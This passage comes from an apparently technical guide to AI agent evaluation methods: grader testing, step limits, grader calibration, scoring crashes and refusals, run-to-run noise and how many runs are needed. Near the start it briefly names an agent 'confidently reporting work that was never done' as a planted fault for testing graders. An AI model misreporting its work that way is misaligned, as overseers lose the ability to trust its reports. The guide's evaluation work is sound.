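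A reference solution and an empty submission test only the two ends of the scale. To test the grader between them, evaluators can take correct solutions and add errors that a real agent might make, such as failing to handle one unusual input, booking the right flight on the wrong day, or confidently reporting work that was never done. The grader should reject every altered version. If it accepts 4 of 40, it probably also accepts some faulty work from real agents, though the share will depend on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones.

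Graders also need to be tested on correct solutions that differ from the reference. Software tests written with one fix in mind will pass that fix, so running them on the reference solution doesn't show whether they would reject other correct ones. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4 percent of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions.

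OpenAI had chosen those 138 problems because models often failed them. Tests that reject correct work cause failures, so flawed problems should be more common in this group than among the other 362, and the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems are sound, the roughly 82 flawed ones make up 16.4 percent of the 500. If their tests rejected every solution except the one the test writers had in mind, an agent that solved everything correctly would score at most about 84 percent, unless it guessed what the tests expected or had seen the answers in training. The audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems. A two-point gap between strong agents on this benchmark may therefore have little to do with programming skill.

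In 2026 OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, and judged about 30 percent of its tasks to be broken. Such a figure estimates the share of broken tasks in a whole benchmark only if the auditors examine every task or a random sample. An evaluator with little money for checking can examine two samples. One is for finding faults, and the best tasks to include are those that every agent fails or that weak agents pass more often than strong ones. The other is drawn at random from the whole benchmark to estimate how common faults are.

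Reading transcripts reveals faults that no prepared submission would trigger. According to the account on Hugging Face, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's organisers found from their logs that one of their harnesses for τ-bench leaked test data to the agent, and they removed that harness in December 2025. They also found that agents broke explicit instructions about the final answer in more than 60 percent of failed tasks. Some of those answers may have been right in substance, so the evaluator has to decide whether following the format is part of the ability being measured and, if it isn't, make the grader more tolerant of format errors.

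Sargent asks modellers to repeat verification and validation whenever they change the model. The evaluator should therefore run the reference solutions, empty submissions and planted errors as an automatic test after each change to the tasks, containers, harness or grader. This test costs little because most of it makes no calls to the evaluated model.

### Setting the limits

Modellers must choose how long to run each simulation. Vandin, Giachini and colleagues (2021) say in *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* that economists often justify this choice poorly. The corresponding settings in an agent evaluation are the limits on steps, tokens, time and money. If a limit is too tight, slow attempts that would have succeeded are counted as failures, and if it is too loose, the evaluation wastes money on attempts that are not progressing.

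A pilot run with a generous limit can show where to set the final one. The evaluator records the step at which each successful attempt finished and then calculates what the score would have been under every lower limit. A hypothetical pilot on 50 tasks with a limit of 400 steps might give these results:

| Limit in steps | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 28% |
| 100 | 21 | 42% |
| 200 | 25 | 50% |
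| 400 | 26 | 52% |

All four rows come from the same attempts, so the differences between them are not due to luck. A limit of 200 steps lowers the score by 2 points and saves up to half the cost of the longest attempts. Reusing attempts this way works only if the agent behaves the same way under every limit. If the harness tells the agent how many steps remain, the agent may hurry under a low limit, so the evaluator needs separate runs for each limit. Agents also differ in pace. A limit chosen from a fast agent's curve will understate a slow agent's performance, so each agent in a comparison needs its own curve.

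Sometimes the curve is still rising at the highest limit that the evaluator can afford. For instance, GPT-6 Astra solved three more of the FrontierMath Erdős problems once it could spend more than $300 on each. In such cases, the evaluator should state the limit with the score, for example as what the system can do for $300 per problem, and publish the whole curve. More spending does not always raise the score, though. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's organisers found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their runs.

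Simulation studies of long-run behaviour also need a warm-up, an early stretch that the modeller discards. A simulated factory, for example, starts empty, so its first hours don't represent a normal day. Misjudging when the warm-up ends can lead to wrong conclusions. Vandin and colleagues re-examined a published model of a prediction market, in which traders bet on future events, and found that the original analysts had made this mistake. As a result, the analysts had wrongly described how wealth was divided among the traders and how the market price depended on the model's settings. Vandin's team could establish this because one member, Giachini, had already derived the model's long-run behaviour mathematically with Bottazzi in 2019.

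Most agent evaluations need no warm-up, because an attempt has a real beginning and its first steps are part of the performance. An agent that keeps notes between tasks is an exception, because its early scores will differ from its later ones. The evaluator must then decide whether the claim is about a new agent or an experienced one.

Other settings can matter as much as the limits. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) reports tests on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The official code deletes the model's earlier reasoning as the conversation proceeds. When the researchers instead kept the reasoning written since the customer's last message, scores were 3 to 5 points higher, and they reported results with that setting. They disclosed the change, but their scores are not comparable with those from the official code. An evaluator who picks settings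 because they raise the score will tend to overstate how well the system performs elsewhere. A better reason to keep the reasoning is that the product people use also keeps it.

Settings can also affect one another, which is why Law (2022), in *How to Build Valid and Credible Simulation Models*, warns against varying one factor at a time. Suppose an agent scores 40 percent with a limit of 100 steps and a small context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). Doubling the steps alone adds nothing because the window fills up, and enlarging the window alone adds 1 point, but doing both adds 10 points. An evaluator who tried each change separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters. A pilot can cover all four combinations of two settings at two levels each. For many settings, Law recommends statistical designs that choose an informative subset of combinations.

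### Calibrating the grader

When a language model or a person grades the work, the evaluator needs to know how often the grades are wrong. The usual method is to have experts grade a sample of attempts without seeing the grader's verdict or the name of the agent. Two error rates matter. Let $a$ be the share of correct attempts that the grader accepts, $b$ the share of incorrect attempts that it accepts, and $p$ the true success rate. The expected score is then

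$$q = a\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.95 and $b$ is 0.10. A weak agent with a true success rate of 20 percent will score 27 percent, and a strong one with a true rate of 80 percent will score 78. The grader flatters the weak agent, slightly underrates the strong one and shrinks the gap between them from 60 points to 51. If both error rates are known, the evaluator can undo the distortion:

$$p = \frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

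The percentage of verdicts on which the grader and experts agree can hide all this. If 90 percent of attempts fail, a grader that rejects everything agrees with the experts 90 percent of the time. So the sample needs enough correct and incorrect attempts to estimate $a$ and $b$ separately. Even a hundred of each gives only rough estimates. If a grader accepts 95 of 100 correct attempts, its true acceptance rate for correct attempts is somewhere between about 89 and 98 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At least two experts should grade each attempt, because their disagreements show how clear the marking rules are.

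The evaluator should also have the grader mark the same attempts several times. If its verdicts change, the grader is adding random variation, which averaging several verdicts will reduce. Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily correct, since a grader can make the same mistake each time. Two graders can also agree because they make the same mistake. Law points out that two simulation models may produce similar results because both contain a similar error. Similarly, two language models may both give high marks to the same kind of confident but wrong answer.

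A stronger grader can cost more than the attempts it grades. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, one attempt with OpenAI's older o1 model costs about $400, according to the Hugging Face account. Grading that attempt costs $66 with the small o3-mini model and about $830 with o1. An evaluator can save every attempt and use the expensive grader on only a random sample, which is enough to estimate how often the cheap grader errs.

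### Anchoring difficulty to human times

A score of 50 percent means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks are. Evaluators can measure that difficulty by timing people on the same tasks. RE-Bench, a research engineering test from the evaluation organisation METR, has seven environments with a cap of 8 hours each, and METR collected 71 attempts by human experts under the same limit.

With measured times for tasks of many lengths, an evaluator can fit a curve to the agent's successes. A common choice is

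$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a task takes a skilled person, $h$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls $h$ the 50 percent time horizon. For an agent with $h$ of 60 minutes and $\beta$ of 1, the curve predicts success on 67 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. Adding easy tasks to the benchmark would raise the agent's percentage score but should leave $h$ roughly where it was.

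The horizon can be no more accurate than the human times. If the people in the sample are new to a codebase and need twice as long as the staff who maintain it, every $t$ doubles and so does $h$, although the agent has not changed. Leaving out people who gave up makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Individual times can also be wrong. Law received 857 loading times for oil tankers, one of them far longer than the rest. He removed it after someone who worked on the loading told him it must be a recording error. An evaluator who finds a nine-hour entry for a small bug should ask the person who did the work before deleting the entry.

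### Why tuned settings need a second set of cases

Suppose an evaluator tries ten wordings of a grader's instructions on 50 expert-marked attempts and keeps the one that agrees best with the experts. If all ten wordings have a true agreement of 85 percent and their errors are independent, the best will show about 92 percent on those 50 attempts by luck alone, but will average 85 percent on new attempts. The evaluator therefore needs to measure and report agreement on a second set of expert-marked attempts that were not used to choose the wording.

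Traffic modellers use separate terms for fitting a model and testing it. FHWA, the US highway agency, uses "calibration" for choosing the parameters that best reproduce local traffic measurements, and "validation" for testing the calibrated model on different traffic data. Kasaie and Kelton (2015), in *Guidelines for Design and Analysis in Agent-Based Simulation Studies*, likewise favour models that predict data not used in calibration over models that only describe the calibration data well. In an evaluation, both the harness and the grader should be tested on data that wasn't used to adjust them. A developer who adjusts an agent's prompts on the tasks that produce its final score will overstate what the agent can do on new ones.

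A second set of cases catches lucky choices, but a model can pass that test and still be wrong in a systematic way. The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan gave this error its own term in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). In simplified form, their equation is

$$y(x) = \eta(x,\theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $y(x)$ is a measurement of the real system under conditions $x$, $\eta(x,\theta)$ is the model's output with its adjustable parameters set to $\theta$, and $\varepsilon$ is random measurement error. The discrepancy $\delta(x)$ is the gap between the model's output and the real system that remains even with the best choice of $\theta$, because the model leaves out something that affects the real system.

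Suppose a grader marks research reports out of ten, and the pass mark is the adjustable parameter. Half the calibration reports are short and half are long. Experts pass 60 percent of the short ones and 40 percent of the long ones. The grader marks long reports too high, and with the best pass mark it passes 50 percent of each kind. Its overall pass rate of 50 percent matches the experts', and it would match again on a second set with the same mix. But $\delta$ is +10 points for short reports and −10 for long ones. If a new agent writes only long reports of the same quality, the grader will pass 50 percent of them where experts would pass 40. A higher pass mark would correct the error on long reports but increase the error on short ones.

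Adding more reports of the same mix would only give a more precise estimate of the average, on which the grader and experts already match. The evaluator has to compare the grader with the experts separately for each condition that might matter, such as report length, subject and the agent that did the work. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* likewise says that experiments for testing a physical model must be spread well across the range of conditions in which people will use it. It adds that an apparent discrepancy may come from missing physics or from a faulty numerical program. Similarly, when the grader and experts disagree, the grader may be judging poorly or a bug may be cutting off the end of long reports. It is therefore better to finish verification before calibration, since the evaluator may otherwise tune the pass mark to compensate for a bug.

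The experts' verdicts are themselves only a stand-in for success in real use, which needs a separate comparison with outcomes outside the test.

### Deciding how crashes, refusals and timeouts count

Some attempts end without a clear success or failure, and the rule for counting them can change the score more than chance does. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts: 45 succeed, 45 fail in the ordinary way and 10 crash. The score is 45 percent if crashes count as failures, but 50 percent (45 out of 90) if the evaluator drops them.

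Counting crashes as failures is right when the agent caused them or when users would experience them too. An agent that starts a program that needs more memory than its stated limit has made a mistake, and a customer who buys the model and harness together also gets their crashes. Dropping crashed runs is right when the cause is outside the system under test and unrelated to the task or the agent's actions, such as a power cut that stops ten containers at random.

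Many crashes fit neither description. Longer attempts have more time to hit a network fault, and they tend to be on harder tasks. If the agent would have solved only 2 of the 10 crashed tasks, its score without crashes would have been 47 percent, and dropping them overstates it by 3 points. Rerunning crashed attempts is better than dropping them because it keeps every task in the average, but some bias remains, since quick attempts are still more likely to finish without crashing. The evaluator can always report the range in which the score would have fallen without crashes, here 45 to 55 percent. If that range is too wide for the decision, the infrastructure needs repair before the main runs. That can be a large job. On AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, two of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks, the organisers met environmental errors in roughly 40 percent of cases, though an error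 does not always end an attempt.

How to score a refusal depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. A refusal is a failure if the claim is that the model completes tasks for customers. But a safety tester may want to know what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. A refusal doesn't show that, and counting it as a failure would make a dangerous model look harmless. The tester should report refusals separately and, where possible, test a version of the model that does not refuse.

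A timeout counts as a failure if the time limit is part of the task. If a busy server used up the time, the evaluator should treat the timeout as an infrastructure fault. Limiting tokens or steps instead avoids much of this ambiguity, because a slow server does not use them up.

The evaluator should write down the rules for handling failed attempts before seeing any scores. Someone who sorts failures afterwards can nearly always find a technical excuse for a few of them, and will look harder for excuses when a favoured agent has done badly. Where possible, a program should sort the attempts by error code, without access to the agent's name. The published result should give the number of crashes, refusals and timeouts for each agent, so readers who prefer another rule can recalculate the score.

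## Measuring the noise and the signal-to-noise ratio

Once the tasks, grader and limits are final, the evaluator needs to run a pilot, testing one system several times without changing anything, to measure how much its score varies. The evaluator can then compare any difference between two systems' scores with that variation.

### A pilot of identical runs

Scores have little room to vary when a system passes or fails nearly every task, so a pilot works best with a system of middling ability. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, chose the model GLM-5.1 for this reason when they piloted their benchmark of programming assistants. Its 32 tasks pair each of 16 scenarios with a neutral and a rude simulated user. The benchmark's index runs from 0 to 100 and is the plain average of six parts: five marks from a language-model judge and the share of tasks that pass formal checks,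 such as the project's own tests.

Five identical runs had a mean index of 67.28 and a standard deviation of 0.94. The formal checks were much less steady:

| Runs passed, out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

Half of the 32 tasks changed outcome. If they vary independently, these counts imply that the share of tasks passed has a standard deviation of about 6.3 percentage points from run to run. Most of this variation doesn't show up in the index because the formal checks make up only a sixth of it, but they still account for 60.5 percent of its variance. The noise in the pass rate is several times the noise in the index, and it is more relevant to a developer who mainly wants working code.

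Totals can also look steady because changes in opposite directions cancel. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) tests the language-model judge of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended prompts. Rerunning the same judge on the same answers moved the total by about a point but changed the outcome on 21.2 percent of prompts. Anyone who uses individual verdicts, for instance to decide which failures to investigate, needs to know how often those verdicts change.

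The tasks whose outcomes change between runs are also the best ones to inspect. Grading the same saved work again shows whether the grader is the cause. If it isn't, comparing the transcripts of a passing and a failing attempt may reveal an unreliable tool or an agent that passed once by a lucky guess.

### How precisely a pilot measures the noise

A standard deviation calculated from a few runs is itself a rough estimate. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of $n$ run scores and $\sigma$ the true value. If the scores follow a normal distribution, $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, so the 95 percent interval for the true value is

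$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where the subscripts give the share of the chi-squared distribution below each value. The table gives the two limits as multiples of the estimate.

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.34 |

For the five runs of GLM-5.1, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.56 to 2.7 points. With three runs, the measured standard deviation can even be zero. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained programming agents under many conditions and tested most of them with three random seeds. In one condition, the mean was 44.00 percent and the standard deviation was 0.00, so all three runs solved the same number of tasks. The median standard deviation across the paper's 78 conditions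 was 1.2 points, which is a much better guide to the noise in that condition than its own three runs.

Each condition adds a little information about the noise, so pooling them gives a more precise estimate. Averaging the variances of 78 conditions with three runs each would give the standard deviation to within about 11 percent, if the noise is similar in all of them.

When tasks are pass-or-fail, the evaluator can also get a precise estimate from the individual outcomes. A task with success chance $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$ and changes outcome between two runs with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is exactly twice as much. So if $D$ tasks change outcome, the number of tasks solved in a run has an estimated standard deviation of

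$$\sqrt{D/2}$$

In the running example with 500 tasks, about 100 would change outcome between two runs. The estimated standard deviation of one run's score is then 7.1 tasks, or 1.41 percentage points, which matches the true value. Chance would move this estimate by more than about 7 percent only one time in twenty. If the estimate used only the two total scores, its upper confidence limit would be 32 times the estimate.

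This shortcut assumes that tasks vary independently, so the evaluator should still compare its result with the spread of total scores across runs from different days.

### The difference between two systems

The simplest signal-to-noise ratio divides the difference between two systems' mean scores by the standard deviation of a single run. Shen and colleagues use this ratio, although they call the denominator the "typical run-to-run variance". A variance is in squared points, and their published figures fit a standard deviation. Their agent averaged 30.00 percent with a standard deviation of 1.41, and an agent trained with a rival method, SWE-smith, averaged 25.27 percent with a standard deviation of 0.61. Dividing the difference by the pooled standard deviation reproduces their ratio of 4.4:

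$$\frac{30.00-25.27}{\sqrt{(1.41^2+0.61^2)/2}} \approx 4.4$$

Shen and colleagues treat a ratio below 1 as noise, a ratio between 1 and 2 as borderline and a ratio above 2 as a likely real effect. These thresholds don't account for the number of runs in each mean. When two identical systems get one run each, their scores differ by more than two standard deviations about 16 percent of the time. With three runs each, and the standard deviation estimated from those six runs, the ratio still exceeds 2 about 7 percent of the time. A laboratory that tests 20 changes that have no effect in this way should expect one or two to pass the threshold, as apparent improvements or losses.

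In the same paper, Shen and colleagues use a different denominator to work out how many seeds are needed for a ratio of 2. They divide by the standard error, which shrinks as runs accumulate, so the ratio grows. A ratio based on the standard deviation of one run does not grow with more runs, so readers need to check which one a paper reports.

Suppose two agents have true scores of 31 and 33 percent, and a single run of either has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The ratio is 2/1.5, or 1.33. If each agent gets one run, the difference between their scores has a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times 1.5$, or 2.12 points. The weaker agent comes out ahead when the difference falls below zero:

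$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-2}{2.12}\right) = \Phi(-0.94) \approx 0.17$$

$\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. Single runs would therefore rank these agents wrongly about 17 percent of the time. The error rate would be 24 percent at a true ratio of 1, 8 percent at 2, and 2 percent at 3. The evaluator has only estimates of the two scores, so the true ratio may be smaller than the estimated one.

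### Rank reversals

Reversals become more likely as a ranking gets longer. *Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models three times on AI4Math, a set of mathematics problems, and divided the results into 12 slices. In 10 of them, a single run ordered at least one pair of models differently from the majority of the three runs. This is not very surprising, because eight models form seven neighbouring pairs. If every pair were as close as the agents with 31 and 33 percent, a single run would get at least one pair wrong about three times in four.

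Reversals can also change the main finding of a study. Shen and colleagues compared ways of cutting long training transcripts to fit the model's context window. The same cut-off did best with two seeds, but with the third it did 2.2 points worse than another. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes that a language model review its work in a fresh session. In the first version, the authors claimed that the ranking of methods held in all three runs, but they had analysed only one. They later issued a correction, reporting that their method came first only in that run.

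The top of a ranking is often more reliable than the middle. In *The Agentic Observer Hackathon* (2026), a contest in running simulated astronomical surveys, each team's agent had three counted runs on each of four tasks. The organisers resampled these runs at random 2,000 times and re-ranked the teams each time. The 90 percent interval for rank spanned at most two places for every team in the top ten, but its median width was 20 places for teams ranked 31 to 60. The median gap between neighbouring teams was 92 points, smaller than the median standard error of a team's score, 149 points, so much of the order in the middle was due to chance. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), the leader and the division into two tiers were robust to variation between runs, but the order within each tier was not.

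The contest's intervals cover only the four tasks the organisers used, and other tasks might have produced another winner. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight open models by how consistently they inferred the structure of prompts, then redrew the prompts at random. The worst model kept its rank in 99 percent of the draws, but the top two kept theirs in only 68 percent each. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. After redrawing both problems and runs, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking at the 95 percent level.

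### The spread across many models

Developers often choose training data by training small models on each candidate dataset and testing them. They hope that the dataset that produces the best small model will also produce the best large one. A benchmark is useful for this only if it ranks the datasets in the same order at both model sizes. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ratio for predicting whether a benchmark will do so.

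Let $m_j$ be the score of finished model $j$ and $\bar m$ the mean over all models. Let $c_1,\dots,c_n$ be the scores of one model's last $n$ checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training, and $\bar c$ their mean. Then

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|}{\bar m}, \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar c}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-\bar c)^2}$$

and the ratio is signal divided by noise. The noise here does not come from repeating the evaluation. It measures how much the score fluctuates as the model goes through its last stretch of training, which costs little to measure because the checkpoints already exist. To see whether it could stand in for other training noise, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten with different starting weights and ten with the training data in different orders. Benchmarks with high checkpoint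 noise also had high variation between these models, with $R^2$ of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. ($R^2$ is the share of variance in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for.)

The main experiment used models trained on 25 datasets, which form 300 pairs. For each benchmark, the researchers measured what they call decision accuracy, the share of pairs that came out in the same order with small models (60 to 750 million parameters) as with billion-parameter models. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio predicted decision accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.626, while signal or noise alone predicted it poorly. The paper's appendix, which compares alternative measures, reports an $R^2$ of 0.569 for the same definition of signal.

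Individual benchmarks can depart far from this trend. SQuAD, a reading test, and ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, had similar ratios of 23.8 and 21.0. Yet models with 150 million parameters predicted the order of the billion-parameter models for 93.0 percent of pairs on ARC Easy and only 59.7 percent on SQuAD, not much better than chance. A high ratio shows that the models differ by more than the noise, but those differences may not persist in larger models.

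Finer scoring can raise the signal-to-noise ratio. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, Heineman and colleagues replaced the pass rate with a measure of how well the model predicts the text of a correct solution. The ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8, and decision accuracy rose from 68.3 to 95.3 percent. Agent evaluations can rarely use this measure because many sequences of actions lead to a correct result. Partial credit for completed steps might have a similar effect, but the study did not test agents.

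The ratio also depends on which models are compared. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, the ratio was 39.8 among models of about 1.5 billion parameters and 8.2 among models of about 32 billion. The noise hardly changed, but the larger models' scores were much closer together. Because the signal depends only on the best and worst scores, adding one very weak model raises the ratio without making the benchmark better at separating strong models. Evaluators should calculate the ratio with models like the ones they intend to compare.

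### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation compares variation between tasks with variation between attempts at one system's tasks. With $B$ and $W$ as the between-task and within-task variances from the earlier section, it is

$$\rho = \frac{B}{B+W}$$

In the running example, this ratio is 0.15/0.25, or 0.6. A value near 1 means success depends almost entirely on which task the agent gets, and a value near 0 means it depends mostly on luck within the task.

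In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues measured the noise with 64 attempts at each question. They used GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools, and a random sample from FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. Both models in the table could search the web.

| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (53 questions) | 0.561 | 0.774 |
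| GAIA level 2 (86) | 0.662 | 0.745 |
| GAIA level 3 (26) | 0.304 | 0.629 |
| FRAMES (50) | 0.735 | 0.496 |

Mustahsan and colleagues call an intraclass correlation below 0.5 poor and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the correlation rises too. Their own results count against this rule. GPT-4o had the lowest correlation on GAIA level 3, but it answered only 6.6 percent of those questions correctly, so its results varied little between questions or between runs. The published variances imply that its score there should have a standard deviation of about 4 points from run to run, compared with about 6 points for GPT-5, even though GPT-5's intraclass correlation is twice as high. On FRAMES, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of the eight systems tested and the lowest intraclass correlation.

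The choice of tasks affects the measure just as strongly. In the running example, removing the 300 tasks that the agent always or never solves would leave only tasks that it has an even chance of solving. $B$ would then be 0, and the intraclass correlation would fall from 0.6 to 0 even though the agent had not changed.

Mustahsan and colleagues' estimates fell as they added attempts, then settled after 8 to 16 attempts per question on GAIA levels 1 and 2 and after about 32 on level 3. For GPT-4o on level 3, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two attempts to 0.304 with 64. Most of the fall comes from their formula, though they attribute it to regression to the mean. The formula does not subtract $W/K$ from the between-task variance, and the resulting error is large with two attempts and negligible with 64.

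Zhou and colleagues made the subtraction and needed far fewer attempts. They estimated the intraclass correlation from two or three runs on half of their problems and compared it with the value on the other half. The average error was 0.09 to 0.11, compared with 0.08 when they used all five runs. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across their models, with a median of 0.744, and about 80 percent of problems had the same outcome in all five runs. The formal checks in Podivilov and colleagues' pilot give a correlation of only about 0.36. Zhou and colleagues tested single answers at a low temperature, so their high correlations may not apply to agents.

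With few tasks, the estimate stays rough no matter how many times the evaluator repeats each one. In *Science Prediction Universe*, five extra runs on 29 tasks gave an estimate of 0.655, with a 95 percent interval from 0.389 to 0.846. Estimates from different kinds of study are also hard to compare. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 0.58 to 0.77 for language-model judges, but its "tasks" are answers and its repeats are new gradings of the same answer.

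### Forced change and internal variability in climate models

Climate modellers use a signal-to-noise ratio to decide whether rising greenhouse gases have changed the climate by more than its natural fluctuations would. They run the same model many times with the same rise in gases, starting each run from a slightly different state. The fluctuations differ from run to run and mostly cancel in the average, so the average change estimates the effect of the gases, called the forced change. The standard deviation of the runs around this average measures the size of the natural fluctuations, called internal variability. The ratio is the forced change divided by this standard deviation.

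Suppose the runs show a region warming by 1.2 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 degrees. The signal-to-noise ratio is 3, and nearly every run will show warming. If rainfall rises by 2 percent on average with a standard deviation of 5 percent, the ratio is 0.4, and about a third of the runs will show less rain. More runs would give a more precise estimate of the average increase, but they would not raise the ratio, because the fluctuations are part of the climate. People in the region will experience only one outcome, so the spread matters to them as well as the average. Similarly, a customer who will use an agent once needs to know how much single attempts vary, even if the evaluator has measured the mean precisely.

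But all the runs use the same model. If its equations exaggerate the effect of the gases, the forced change will be too large in every run, and the ratio will be too high.

### High ratios from stable errors

The same thing happens in AI evaluations when a fault affects every run. Kimi K2.6 came last in Podivilov and colleagues' ranking with an index of 28.1, which is 17 points below the next system, or about 18 times the standard deviation from their pilot. But in its reviews, the judge traced most of the model's failed tool calls to badly formed requests, which the researchers attribute to a fault at the service that hosted the model. The same service's copy of GLM-5.1 scored 60.6, against 67.3 for the copy the researchers ran on their own machines. That difference is about 7 times the standard deviation, though both copies are the same model.

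A judge can also favour one side consistently. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of transcripts, one from each model. The judges chose different winners in 23 percent of comparisons, made up of 18 percent where each preferred its own model family and only 5 percent where each preferred the other's. Repeating the evaluation with only one of these judges would reproduce that judge's preference.

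*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compares the two kinds of error. It tested 15 expected orderings of pairs of models and had each judge repeat its verdicts ten times. Only eight orderings held under every judge. Of the other seven, the judges disagreed with one another on three, a judge's own verdicts were unstable on two, and all the judges contradicted the expected order on two. An evaluator who repeated the test with only one judge could have found the instability but not the disagreements between judges.

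## Choosing the number of runs

Once a pilot has shown how much a system's score varies from run to run, the evaluator can calculate how many runs the main study needs. The formula depends on the claim. Publishing one system's score requires enough runs to make its uncertainty small, while showing that one system beats another requires enough to distinguish a real difference from noise. People who run cheap simulations often continue until the average stops moving, but this is a weak guide on its own.

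All the run counts below apply to a fixed set of tasks and leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

### Runs for a chosen precision

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of a single run's score and $n$ the number of runs. The 95 percent interval for the mean extends $1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$ to either side. If the evaluator wants this half-width to be $h$, solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{h}\right)^2$$

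In the running example, $s$ is 1.41 percentage points, so an interval of plus or minus 1 point takes 8 runs and one of plus or minus half a point takes 31. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many runs. The figure 1.96 applies when the evaluator already knows $s$ well. An evaluator who estimates $s$ only from the total scores of the same few runs must use a larger figure from the t distribution, which raises the number of runs for the 1-point interval from 8 to 11.

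For traffic models, the US Federal Highway Administration recommends making a few initial runs, calculating the standard deviation of an output such as travel time, choosing an acceptable width for the confidence interval, and calculating how many runs that width requires.

Byrne's *How Many Times Should a Stochastic Model Be Run?* applies the same rule to simulations of human thinking. In his example, people make errors on 3.6 percent of trials in one condition and 7.0 percent in another. A modeller wants to know whether a simulation really predicts different error rates. Each run ends in an error or a correct answer, so $s$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the error rate. Byrne sets the half-width at 1.7 points, half the gap between the conditions, and gets 462 runs for the first condition and 866 for the second. Many modellers run their simulation once for each human subject in the original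 experiment. Byrne objects that the number of subjects depends on the cost of recruiting people, which has nothing to do with how much the simulation varies.

Modellers can also set the precision as a percentage of the mean. Huang, Morvan and colleagues (2019), in *SPSC*, did this for a simulated ecosystem in which predators hunt prey and prey eat vegetation. They used 150 pilot runs to calculate how many runs would estimate each population's average size to within 5 percent. The prey averaged 784 animals with a standard deviation of 698, which requires 1,219 runs. The predators averaged 129 with a standard deviation of 197, which requires 3,600 runs, enough for both populations. For a precision of 0.5 percent the paper reports 7,249,285 runs, but this appears to be a mistake. Dividing the permitted error by ten multiplies the number of runs by a hundred, so the paper's formula gives about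 360,000.

An AI evaluation rarely needs thousands of runs, because each run already averages over many tasks. The agent in the running example has a mean of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 1.41 points, so two runs would estimate its mean score to within 5 percent. A percentage of the mean is a poor target for weak systems. If an agent solves 2 percent of 500 tasks, 5 percent of its mean is only 0.1 points, or half a task. Evaluators should therefore state the half-width in points.

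### Runs for comparing two systems

Suppose an evaluator runs each of two agents $n$ times, and each agent's scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ across runs. The difference between their mean scores has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. In a test at the 5 percent level, the evaluator concludes that the agents differ when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5 percent of the time if the agents are equally good.

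The power of the test is its chance of detecting a real difference $\Delta$. The observed gap varies around $\Delta$, and 80 percent of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. For 80 percent power, $\Delta$ must therefore be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

$$\Delta = (1.96+0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 2\,(2.80)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

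Bjarnason and colleagues used this formula with the lowest, median and highest standard deviations from their twelve configurations on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the number of runs per agent.

| True difference | Standard deviation 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
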